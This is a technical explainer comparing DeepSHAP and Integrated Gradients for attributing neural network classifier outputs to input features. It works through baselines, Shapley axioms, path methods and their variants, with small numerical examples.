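# DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients: how two attribution methods for neural network classifiers compare

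## Attributions, baselines and the Shapley value

DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG) are two methods for explaining a neural network classifier's output on a single input. Each takes a trained network and an input, such as a photograph that the network labels "fireboat", and returns a number for every pixel, meant to measure how much that pixel raised or lowered the network's score for that label. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presented IG. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed DeepSHAP as a fast approximation to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

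### Logits, attributions and baselines

A classifier computes a score for each class, called the class's logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax function, or a sigmoid if there is a single yes-or-no output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, take the logit as the quantity to explain. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show why with a small example. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and a sigmoid follows. With both features at 0, the probability is 0.5. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, it is almost exactly 1, and the whole rise of 0.5 is attributed to $x_1$. If both features are 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, so the two features split the same rise and each is attributed 0.25. The attribution to $x_1$ has halved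 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

Practice varies on which output to explain, since Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for a network with outputs between 0 and 1. Attributions for logits can also mislead, because adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A feature can therefore raise the "fireboat" logit without affecting the decision. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class.

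An attribution is a signed number for each input feature, giving its share of the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a baseline. The baseline is a single reference input, such as a black image. It is needed because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, blaming a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Every pixel in a network's input must hold some value, so the baseline supplies the value that stands for absence.

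Attributions need a baseline even when the model is linear. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) illustrates this with the model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. For a baseline $x'$, the attribution to feature $i$ is $w_i (x_i - x'_i)$, which equals $w_i x_i$ only if the baseline is zero. A feature with weight 2 and value 10 contributes 20 relative to a baseline of 0, but 2 relative to a baseline of 9.

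Zero can be a poor baseline for representing a missing feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature, and a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, the patient's blood sugar equals its baseline value, so IG gives it no importance. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and has a network score close to zero, and they choose a black image. The attributions then add up to nearly the whole score of the input image.

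That last remark assumes that attributions add up to something. Completeness is the property that they do:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$, $x$ is the input and $x'$ is the baseline. Completeness is called "efficiency" in game theory, "local accuracy" in Lundberg and Lee's paper, and "summation-to-delta" in Shrikumar and colleagues' paper. It fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features, so a method that assigned the entire difference in output to the top-left pixel would satisfy it.

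### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show most of what can go wrong:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of such networks and is defined as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The input to explain is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The sum inside the ReLU is −1 at the baseline, so the output is 0. At the input, the sum and the output are both 2. A complete attribution has to divide this increase of 2 between the two features.

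The candidate that needs the least computation is gradient times input. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives a counterpart to the $w_i x_i$ of the linear model. At (2, 1) the unit is active and both rates are 1, so the attributions are (2, 1). They sum to 3, but the output rose by only 2.

The surplus of 1 comes from the unit's bias, the constant −1 inside the ReLU. Along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the output stays at 0 until the inputs offset the bias, but the gradient at (2, 1) doesn't reflect this. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same failure in a single ReLU with a bias of −10. The attribution is 0 just below $x = 10$ and jumps to slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output is still close to 0.

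In that failure the function is flat near the baseline. When the function is instead flat near the input, the problem is called saturation. A feature matters, but its gradient at the input is zero or close to it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it reaches 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and gradient times input assigns the only feature an attribution of zero.

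Large networks do this too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the inventors of IG on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, describes an image network that gives the label "fireboat" a probability of 0.999961 for one photograph. Gradient times input, summed over the photograph, comes to only 0.000046, and the pixels it highlights lie below a bridge, away from the boat. When the researchers scaled the photograph's brightness up from black, the score levelled off by about a fifth of full brightness. The gradient is taken at full brightness, where the score is nearly flat, so it misses the earlier rise.

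Like gradients, switching features off one at a time and measuring how much the output falls can fail under saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. With both inputs at 1, turning off either one changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant, even though turning off both takes the output to 0.

### The Shapley value

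How much a feature adds depends on which other features are already present. Lloyd Shapley addressed this problem in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and must divide it. Under his rule, players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount they add when they join, averaged over every possible order.

For a classifier, the players are the features and the payoff is the output. A feature that has not yet joined keeps its baseline value; Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. Write $v(S)$ for the output when the features in the set $S$ have their input values and the rest have their baseline values, and $n$ for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

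$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is what $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. (Strictly, game theory wants $v$ to be 0 for the empty set. Subtracting $f(x')$ from every $v(S)$ arranges that and cancels inside the bracket.)

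The two-input network has only two orders:

| Order | Added by $x_1$ | Added by $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | $f(2,0) - f(0,0) = 1$ | $f(2,1) - f(2,0) = 1$ |
| $x_2$ first | $f(2,1) - f(0,1) = 2$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The exact baseline Shapley attribution is therefore (1.5, 0.5), which sums to 2 as completeness requires. The ratio between the two features is three to one, compared with two to one under gradient times input, because only $x_1$ can clear the threshold alone.

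The argument for averaging over orders is that, as Shapley proved, it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every possible $v$. Efficiency is another name for completeness. The dummy axiom requires that a feature that never changes the output gets zero. Symmetry requires equal shares for two features that play the same role in the function and have the same values as each other, both in the input and in the baseline. Linearity requires that if one function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

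The proof, which Sarpong and Commey retrace, is short enough to work through on the example. It splits the payoff into pieces, each of which appears only when every feature in a particular group is present. Alone, $x_1$ produces 1 and $x_2$ produces 0; together they produce 2. One unit therefore requires only $x_1$, and the other requires both features. The dummy axiom and efficiency assign the first unit to $x_1$, and symmetry divides the second equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Linearity lets us add these shares, which gives 1.5 and 0.5 again without considering the order in which features are added.

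Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of properties: local accuracy, "missingness" (an absent feature gets zero attribution) and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every combination of other features, its attribution must not fall. They conclude that any additive attribution method that doesn't use Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency.

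That result holds only once someone has chosen $v$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the values of the features in $S$, rather than using a single baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi found that attributions under this definition can violate the dummy axiom as most people would read it. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. Those seven still received nonzero attributions under the conditional definition, whereas Baseline Shapley gave them zero. A pixel's Shapley value is therefore not well defined until one specifies what it means for a feature to be absent.

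### The cost of the exact calculation

A set of $n$ features has $2^n$ on-off combinations. Twenty features, roughly the practical limit according to Sarpong and Commey, have about a million. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and the number of combinations has more than 3,000 digits.

Recent work has raised the limit, but not to anywhere near the size of an image. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) ran the standard enumeration program on tabular data. It handled $2^{20}$ combinations but ran out of graphics card memory on larger problems. Their own algorithm bounds the output over whole families of combinations at once, and it computed exact values for up to $2^{25}$ combinations. In one case, a handwritten digit cut into 64 patches, it finished in 34 seconds because the output was constant across enormous numbers of combinations. But on three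 tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features, it could not produce even tight bounds.

A better algorithm is unlikely to make Shapley values efficient to compute for neural networks in general. The problem is #P-hard, which places it among counting problems that computer scientists consider harder than NP-hard ones. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for several kinds of network, even the simplest version, which uses a single baseline, is hard to compute.

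The usual solution is to sample some of the orders at random. This still takes a lot of computation for images. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a single order requires one run of the network per feature, or 10,000 runs for that small greyscale picture, while IG typically needs between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

Integrated Gradients (IG) averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, rather than averaging over the orders in which features can be added. Both flat and steep stretches of the path therefore count toward the attribution. DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley value by passing contributions backward through the network layer by layer. The version in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) averages the result over a background set of many baselines.

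### From attributions to heatmaps

A reader can take in the attributions for ten table columns as a list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 attributions, one for each red, green and blue value, so people look at them as a picture, and somebody has to decide how to draw it.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds up the three colour attributions of each pixel, takes the absolute value, and caps the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not make the rest too dim. Brighter pixels are then more important. The blog post from Unofficial Google Data Science takes absolute values before adding, then multiplies the photograph by the result, which dims the unimportant parts. A pixel with +3 for red and −3 for blue therefore scores 0 under the first recipe and 6 under the second. Multiplying by the photograph also means that a black pixel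 stays black whatever its attribution. Two published heatmaps may therefore differ because of how they were drawn, even if the attributions are the same.

Both recipes also discard the sign, so a pixel that counted against the class looks the same as one that counted for it. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign when they explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, showing positive attributions in green and negative ones in red. The insides of the lesions had negative attributions and the edges had positive ones, which suggested to them that the network was relying on the lesions' boundaries.

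## The case for Integrated Gradients

For each feature, IG multiplies the average gradient along the straight line from baseline to input by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline $x'$ to 1 at the input $x$. If the baseline is a black image, the points on the line are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to full, and $\alpha$ is the brightness.

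For the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$, so the sum inside the ReLU is $3\alpha - 1$. This is negative until $\alpha = 1/3$ and positive afterwards. Both gradients are therefore 0 on the first third of the line and 1 on the rest, so they average 2/3. Multiplying this average by the distances 2 and 1 gives attributions of (4/3, 2/3). They sum to 2, exactly the rise in output, whereas gradient times input overshot it.

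The average also handles saturation. In $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the gradient is 1 for $x$ between 0 and 1, then 0 for $x$ between 1 and 2. The average gradient from 0 to 2 is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature an attribution of 1, the full rise in $f$. The fireboat photograph is a similar case. According to the post on Unofficial Google Data Science, the gradients at low brightness highlight the boat and its spout of water, while those nearer full brightness shift towards the surroundings. The low-brightness gradients are much larger, so they dominate the average.

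### Computing the integral

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

With $m = 10$, seven of the ten points in the two-input example fall where the ReLU is active. The attributions are (1.4, 0.7) and sum to 2.1, which is 5% too high. With $m = 100$, they sum to 2.01.

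Completeness lets users detect this error without knowing the correct attributions, because the attributions should sum to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the usual 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of this difference, and they advise increasing $m$ if it is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network. The check covers only the total, so errors of opposite sign in two pixels would cancel and go undetected. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) warn that the numerical error can become substantial where gradients vary sharply along the path.

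Integrated Gradients requires only the network's gradients, which deep-learning software already computes for training, so nobody has to write special rules for each kind of layer.

IG has also revealed faults in neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. The researchers traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond always contributed identically. In another network, which sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, IG showed that the name "charles" was pushing the output towards "yes or no".

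### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues chose IG by writing down properties that any good attribution method should have and looking for a method that has them. They had considered two tests, but in neither could they separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network. The first test alters the top-ranked pixels and measures how far the score drops, but the altered images may look like nothing in the training data, and the score might drop for that reason alone. The second measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object, but a network can make real use of the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

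Four of these properties also hold for the Shapley value: completeness, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. IG has all four:

- **Completeness.** Over a short step along the line, the change in output equals the sum over features of gradient times movement. Adding up the steps gives $f(x) - f(x')$.
- **Linearity.** The gradient of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their gradients.
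- **Symmetry.** If two interchangeable features start at the same value and end at the same value, they are equal all along the line and so have equal gradients.
- **Dummy.** A feature that never affects the output has a gradient of zero everywhere.

Another axiom, sensitivity, addresses saturation. It requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. Gradient times input violates this axiom, as the flat function above shows. IG satisfies it because unchanged features receive zero attribution, so by completeness the changed feature's attribution equals the whole difference in output.

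Unlike DeepSHAP, IG satisfies the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues offer two reasons for the axiom. First, attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this task doesn't refer to how the network is wired. Second, a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and the random starting point may decide which of them training reaches. Suppose two training runs produce networks that agree on every possible patient. Without implementation invariance, a method could attribute a diagnosis mainly to blood pressure in one network and mainly to age in the other.

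IG satisfies the axiom because a gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Software calculates the gradient layer by layer, but the chain rule guarantees the same result for any arrangement of layers that computes the same function. DeepLIFT instead passes ratios of finite differences backward. The chain rule does not hold for these ratios in general, so DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which builds on it, can give different attributions to equivalent networks.

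Implementation invariance suits someone who wants to know which inputs an output depends on, but anyone asking how the network arrived at that output may well care about its internal structure. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that IG doesn't show how features interact or what logic combines them.

### Players that join by degrees

The 2017 formula has a counterpart in game theory, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 and economists use to share costs. Suppose several towns draw on one waterworks, whose cost depends on how much water each town demands. The Shapley value adds towns one at a time, each with its full demand. The Aumann-Shapley value raises all the demands together, in proportion, and charges each town its marginal cost along the way. IG is the Aumann-Shapley value with features in place of towns and the network's output in place of the cost.

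The two-input network shows how the Shapley and Aumann-Shapley values are related. Suppose $x_1$, which has the value 2, is split into two players worth 1 each, and $x_2$ is kept as a third player worth 1. The three are interchangeable because the output depends only on their sum. Together they raise the output by 2, so each has a Shapley value of 2/3. The two halves of $x_1$ therefore receive 4/3 in total and $x_2$ receives 2/3, the same as under IG. The Shapley attributions were (1.5, 0.5) only because $x_1$ was added all at once. For smooth functions in general, the Shapley values of the pieces, summed for each feature, approach the Aumann-Shapley value as the features are cut into ever smaller pieces.

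IG and the Shapley value can give different attributions for the same function. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, because increasing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

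However, the example also shows a weakness of IG, which is that a small change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to the other. At (1, 1.01) all the credit goes to $x_1$, and at (1.01, 1) it all goes to $x_2$, whereas the Shapley split stays equal. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) prove more generally, in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, that in networks with ReLU or maximum units there may be no fixed limit on how much IG attributions change for a given small change in the input.

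Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give an example that favours IG. For $f = x_1^{100}\,x_2$, with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 2, the Shapley value splits the output equally, while IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and $x_2$ a share of 1/101, in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, though it has some justification, since setting either feature to zero makes the whole output zero.

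### Is IG the only method that satisfies the axioms?

The post on Unofficial Google Data Science describes IG as "essentially the unique method" with all these properties, up to certain averages. If that were right, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to accept IG.

The argument goes through path methods, which generalise IG from the straight line to any path $\gamma(t)$ that leads from the baseline to the input:

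$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledge from the start that the Shapley value, which averages over paths that change one feature at a time, also satisfies all the axioms. IG is therefore, at best, unique among methods that use a single path.

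Even that claim is false as stated. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, observe that the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They construct paths that are straight in that case and curved otherwise. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the path is $(t + t^2,\ t^2)$. On this curve the ReLU in the two-input network switches on at (0.75, 0.25). From there $x_1$ increases by another 1.25 and $x_2$ by 0.75, so the attributions are (1.25, 0.75) instead of (4/3, 2/3). They still sum to 2, and the method violates none of the axioms. Lerma and Lucas admit that their path is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines.

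Lerma and Lucas also found a gap in the proof of completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the network's function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. This is too weak, because Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas repaired the proof by adding two conditions. The output must change by no more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input, which holds for common networks, and the gradient must exist at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the gradient does not exist anywhere on the line between them.

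The claim about path methods has a more serious problem. Sundararajan and colleagues took it from a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman proved in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that in cost sharing, costs never fall when demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which also allows paths that double back.

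In the two-input network, one such path raises $x_2$ to 1 and then $x_1$ to 2, returns to the baseline by lowering $x_2$ and then $x_1$, and repeats the outward trip. The resulting attributions are (3, −1). They sum to 2, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms, but $x_2$ gets a negative attribution even though raising it never lowers the network's output.

Lundstrom and colleagues rule this out with a further axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. They prove that a method satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average over paths along which no feature reverses direction. Both IG and the Shapley value belong to this class, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

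Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several axioms that single out IG. One is affine scale invariance, which requires that attributions not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. The curved path of Lerma and Lucas violates this axiom. If $x_1$ is measured in units twice as large, the input (2, 1) becomes (1, 1), their path becomes straight, and the attributions change from (1.25, 0.75) to (4/3, 2/3). Features that differ from the baseline can always be rescaled to start at 0 and end at 1, and symmetry then forces them to move together. Among methods that use a single path that never doubles back, IG is therefore the only one that preserves symmetry and doesn't depend on units. The Shapley value doesn't depend on units either, and is excluded only because it doesn't use a single path.

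Other axioms exclude the Shapley value directly. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The two-input network meets these conditions, and IG's attributions have the required ratio of two to one, while the Shapley value's ratio is three to one. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's gradient is never larger than another's, its attribution per unit of change from the baseline must not be larger either. The gradients in the two-input network are always equal, so the attributions per unit must be equal too. IG attributes 2/3 per unit to both features, while the Shapley value attributes 0.75 per unit to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$.

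These theorems are sound, but they support IG only if one accepts their axioms. Someone who prefers the Shapley value in the two-input example has no reason to accept proportionality, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that proportionality seems more sensible for costs than for machine learning. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists and expect that other properties, suited to other uses, would exclude IG.

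*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a different extra axiom, meant for attributions between a network's hidden layers. It requires that if the coordinates are rotated so that the activations lie along a single axis, that axis receives all the credit. This suits hidden layers, which have no natural set of axes, better than pixels, which do. The proof sketch also relies on Friedman's theorem to get to path methods, so it seems to need the same repair. One commenter on the post rejects completeness, without which most of these uniqueness results fail.

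### Unrealistic inputs along the path

The main objection to IG is that some of the gradients it averages may be meaningless. It computes them at images on the line, such as a photograph at a tenth of its normal brightness, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

Exact baseline Shapley also runs the network on unrealistic images, in which some pixels keep their real values and the rest are black. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that these images would produce artifacts. The objection is therefore a weaker reason to prefer exact baseline Shapley to Integrated Gradients, though the dim photographs that Integrated Gradients uses are still unrealistic.

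*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) found that the gradient is typically about ten times larger than the rate at which the output changes along the straight-line path. Most of the gradient therefore points in directions the path does not follow. At each step, this part of the gradient adds to the attributions of some pixels and subtracts from those of others, with almost no effect on the output. Because gradients at different points on the path resemble one another, these amounts build up as noise instead of averaging out, and irrelevant pixels end up with sizeable attributions. The completeness check can't detect this, because the unwanted amounts cancel in the total.

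Whether this is a fault of IG depends on what one wants explained. The network does have those gradients on dim photographs, and IG averages them accurately. But nobody asked about dim photographs, which are included because IG uses a straight-line path.

### Changing the path

Kapishnikov and colleagues respond by letting the network influence the route. At each step, their method, Guided IG, computes the gradient and finds the pixels that have not yet reached their final values. It moves only the 10% of these with the smallest gradients towards the input. Pixels with large gradients don't move until their gradients shrink or no other pixels remain. Because this route can end up far from the straight line, the researchers also tried a version with "anchors", points on the line that the path must pass through.

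They scored each method by how well its attributions separated pixels inside human annotations from pixels outside them, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance:

| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception network) | Open Images photographs | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
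| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |

Guided IG did better than IG on ordinary photographs. On retina scans, it did much worse without anchors and slightly better with them. The edge detector doesn't use the network, yet it beat IG on Open Images, which suggests that agreement with human annotations is a poor guide to what a network uses. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which reveals only the highlighted regions to the network and measures how quickly its score recovers. On Open Images, IG scored 0.694, Guided IG without anchors 0.634, and Guided IG with 40 anchors 0.734. Guided IG thus beat IG on this test only when anchors kept its path fairly close to the straight line.

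Guided IG keeps completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, and Kapishnikov and colleagues offer a proof of symmetry. They don't settle whether it satisfies linearity, which seems unlikely to hold in general because the path for a sum of two networks need not match the path for either one. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also uses a path that depends on the network, in this case the shortest one under a distance measure derived from the network's gradients.

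Other researchers try to keep the path among realistic images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists methods that gradually remove blur from the photograph, and others that generate the intermediate images with a diffusion model or another image generator. With a generator, the attributions depend on a second network as well as the classifier. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows a causal graph of the features instead. It retains all but one of the original axioms, but the user has to supply the graph.

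Martino and Tschiatschek's method does not use a baseline image. It starts at the input and changes it step by step until the classifier's probabilities are as close as possible to equal for all classes. On six ImageNet networks, the method clearly improved one measure of quality but was only competitive on the others. Completeness holds relative to the final image, for which the class probabilities may still be unequal.

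*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight line but averages IG over baselines taken from it. The resulting attributions no longer satisfy completeness. With uniform sampling, the attributions in the two-input example become (8/9, 4/9), which sum to 4/3 instead of 2.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) looks for a better way to divide the change in output at each step among the features. One existing rule divides it in proportion to squared gradients, which would give (1, 1) in the two-input example. But *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, once the path is fixed, only the path formula given earlier satisfies a set of axioms, so any other division breaks at least one of them.

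That result leaves the choice of path open, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* proposes choosing it with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) tests what such a path adds. It separates every method of this kind into a choice of baselines and a deviation from the straight line. It proves that if the cost is squared distance and the transport is exact, the deviation is zero, so the method reduces to ordinary IG with a different baseline for each input.

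## The case for DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP runs the network on the input and on a set of baselines, usually training examples, and computes attributions from the activations in those runs. It doesn't use a path of dimmed photographs between baseline and input, so the main objection to IG doesn't apply.

Lundberg and Lee used a theorem to choose Shapley values as their target attributions, but calculating them exactly requires far too much computation for a network. They turned to DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, which sends differences from a baseline through the network in a single backward pass and already satisfied local accuracy and missingness. Lundberg and Lee proposed keeping DeepLIFT's procedure but choosing its rules so that each small component of the network received its own Shapley values. Chen and colleagues later argued for comparing the input with many real examples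 instead of one artificial baseline. The case for DeepSHAP is therefore that it approximates the Shapley value, makes realistic comparisons and needs little computation, though each of these claims is only partly true.

In their 2021 preprint, Chen and colleagues used "DeepSHAP" for the version that averages over many baselines, which is also what the name usually means in software. In the published 2022 article, they renamed that version G-DeepSHAP and kept "DeepSHAP" for the 2017 version, which used the average of the background examples as its only baseline.

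### Passing differences backward

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two runs. It then gives each connection a multiplier, which is like the gradient used in training but covers the whole difference instead of an infinitesimal step.

For a nonlinear unit with a single input $z$ and output $y$, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to

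$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}$$

where $\Delta$ means the value on the input minus the value on the baseline. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each term is just its weight. Biases drop out, because they are the same in both runs. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do: multiply them along each route from a feature to the output, then add up the routes. The attribution to feature $i$ is its total multiplier times $x_i - x'_i$.

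In the two-input network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, the sum inside the ReLU rises by 3 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), while the output rises by 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. Both weights are 1, so each feature's multiplier is also 2/3, and the attributions are (4/3, 2/3). These match IG's attributions, although DeepLIFT uses only the network's values at the baseline and the input.

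In a network with one more layer, the multipliers along a path are multiplied together. For example, the saturating network of Shrikumar and colleagues computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ and outputs $1 - h$. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and $h$ falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/2. The weight from each feature to the ReLU is −1, and so is the weight from $h$ to the output. Each feature's multiplier is therefore $(-1) \times 1/2 \times (-1) = 1/2$, and since each feature changes by 1, its attribution is also 1/2. Gradient times input and switching off one feature at a time both gave the two features zero in this network.

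The Rescale rule also removes the jump that gradient times input shows at a ReLU with a bias of −10. Just above $x = 10$, the attribution equals the tiny increase in the output. If a unit's input hardly differs between the two runs, the division becomes unstable, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary gradient, which the ratio approaches.

DeepSHAP repeats this calculation for every baseline in the background set $D$ and averages the results:

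$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b \in D}\phi_i(x, b)$$

Suppose the two-input network has a background set of two baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives attributions of (4/3, 2/3), as before. At (1, 1) the ReLU is already active with an output of 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the attributions are (1, 0). The average attributions are (7/6, 1/3). They sum to 1.5, which is the network's output of 2 for the input minus its average output of 0.5 over the background set.

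### A background of real examples

The average over baselines follows from a particular definition of absence. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee found it difficult to estimate the conditional expectation in their definition of $v(S)$, so they computed something simpler, in which absent features take the values they have in a background example, whatever the values of the features that are present:

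$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{b \in D} f(x_S, b_{N \setminus S})$$

Shapley values are linear in $v$, so the Shapley value under this definition is the average of the exact baseline Shapley values over the background set. Averaging therefore adds no error, and the only errors come from DeepLIFT's approximation for each baseline and from sampling if $D$ is a subset of the training data. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 baselines were enough for consistent attributions.

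They also defend the simpler definition on its merits. Under the conditional definition, a feature can receive credit because it is correlated with something the network uses, which makes it hard to tell what a faulty network depends on. Researchers also disagree about how to estimate the conditional expectation, whereas the simpler definition has one agreed procedure. Someone who wants correlated features to share credit can train the network to rely on all of them.

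Users can also choose a background set to suit their question. Chen and colleagues used data from an American health survey to train a network to predict death within 15 years, then explained its output for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the whole survey population, his age and gender dominated the explanation, because the population included many women and younger people. When they compared him only with older men, gender no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. An epidemiologist would probably prefer the second comparison, because it puts less weight on age, which a patient cannot change.

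To choose such groups automatically, they clustered the survey participants by age and gender. They then tested attributions for the older men by replacing features, in order of attribution, with the average values for older men. Attributions relative to the older-male cluster predicted the effect on the output substantially better than attributions relative to the general population. This is largely expected, because the replacement values came from the same group as the better-scoring baselines. The test shows that the attributions explain the output relative to the chosen background, but not that one background is better in general.

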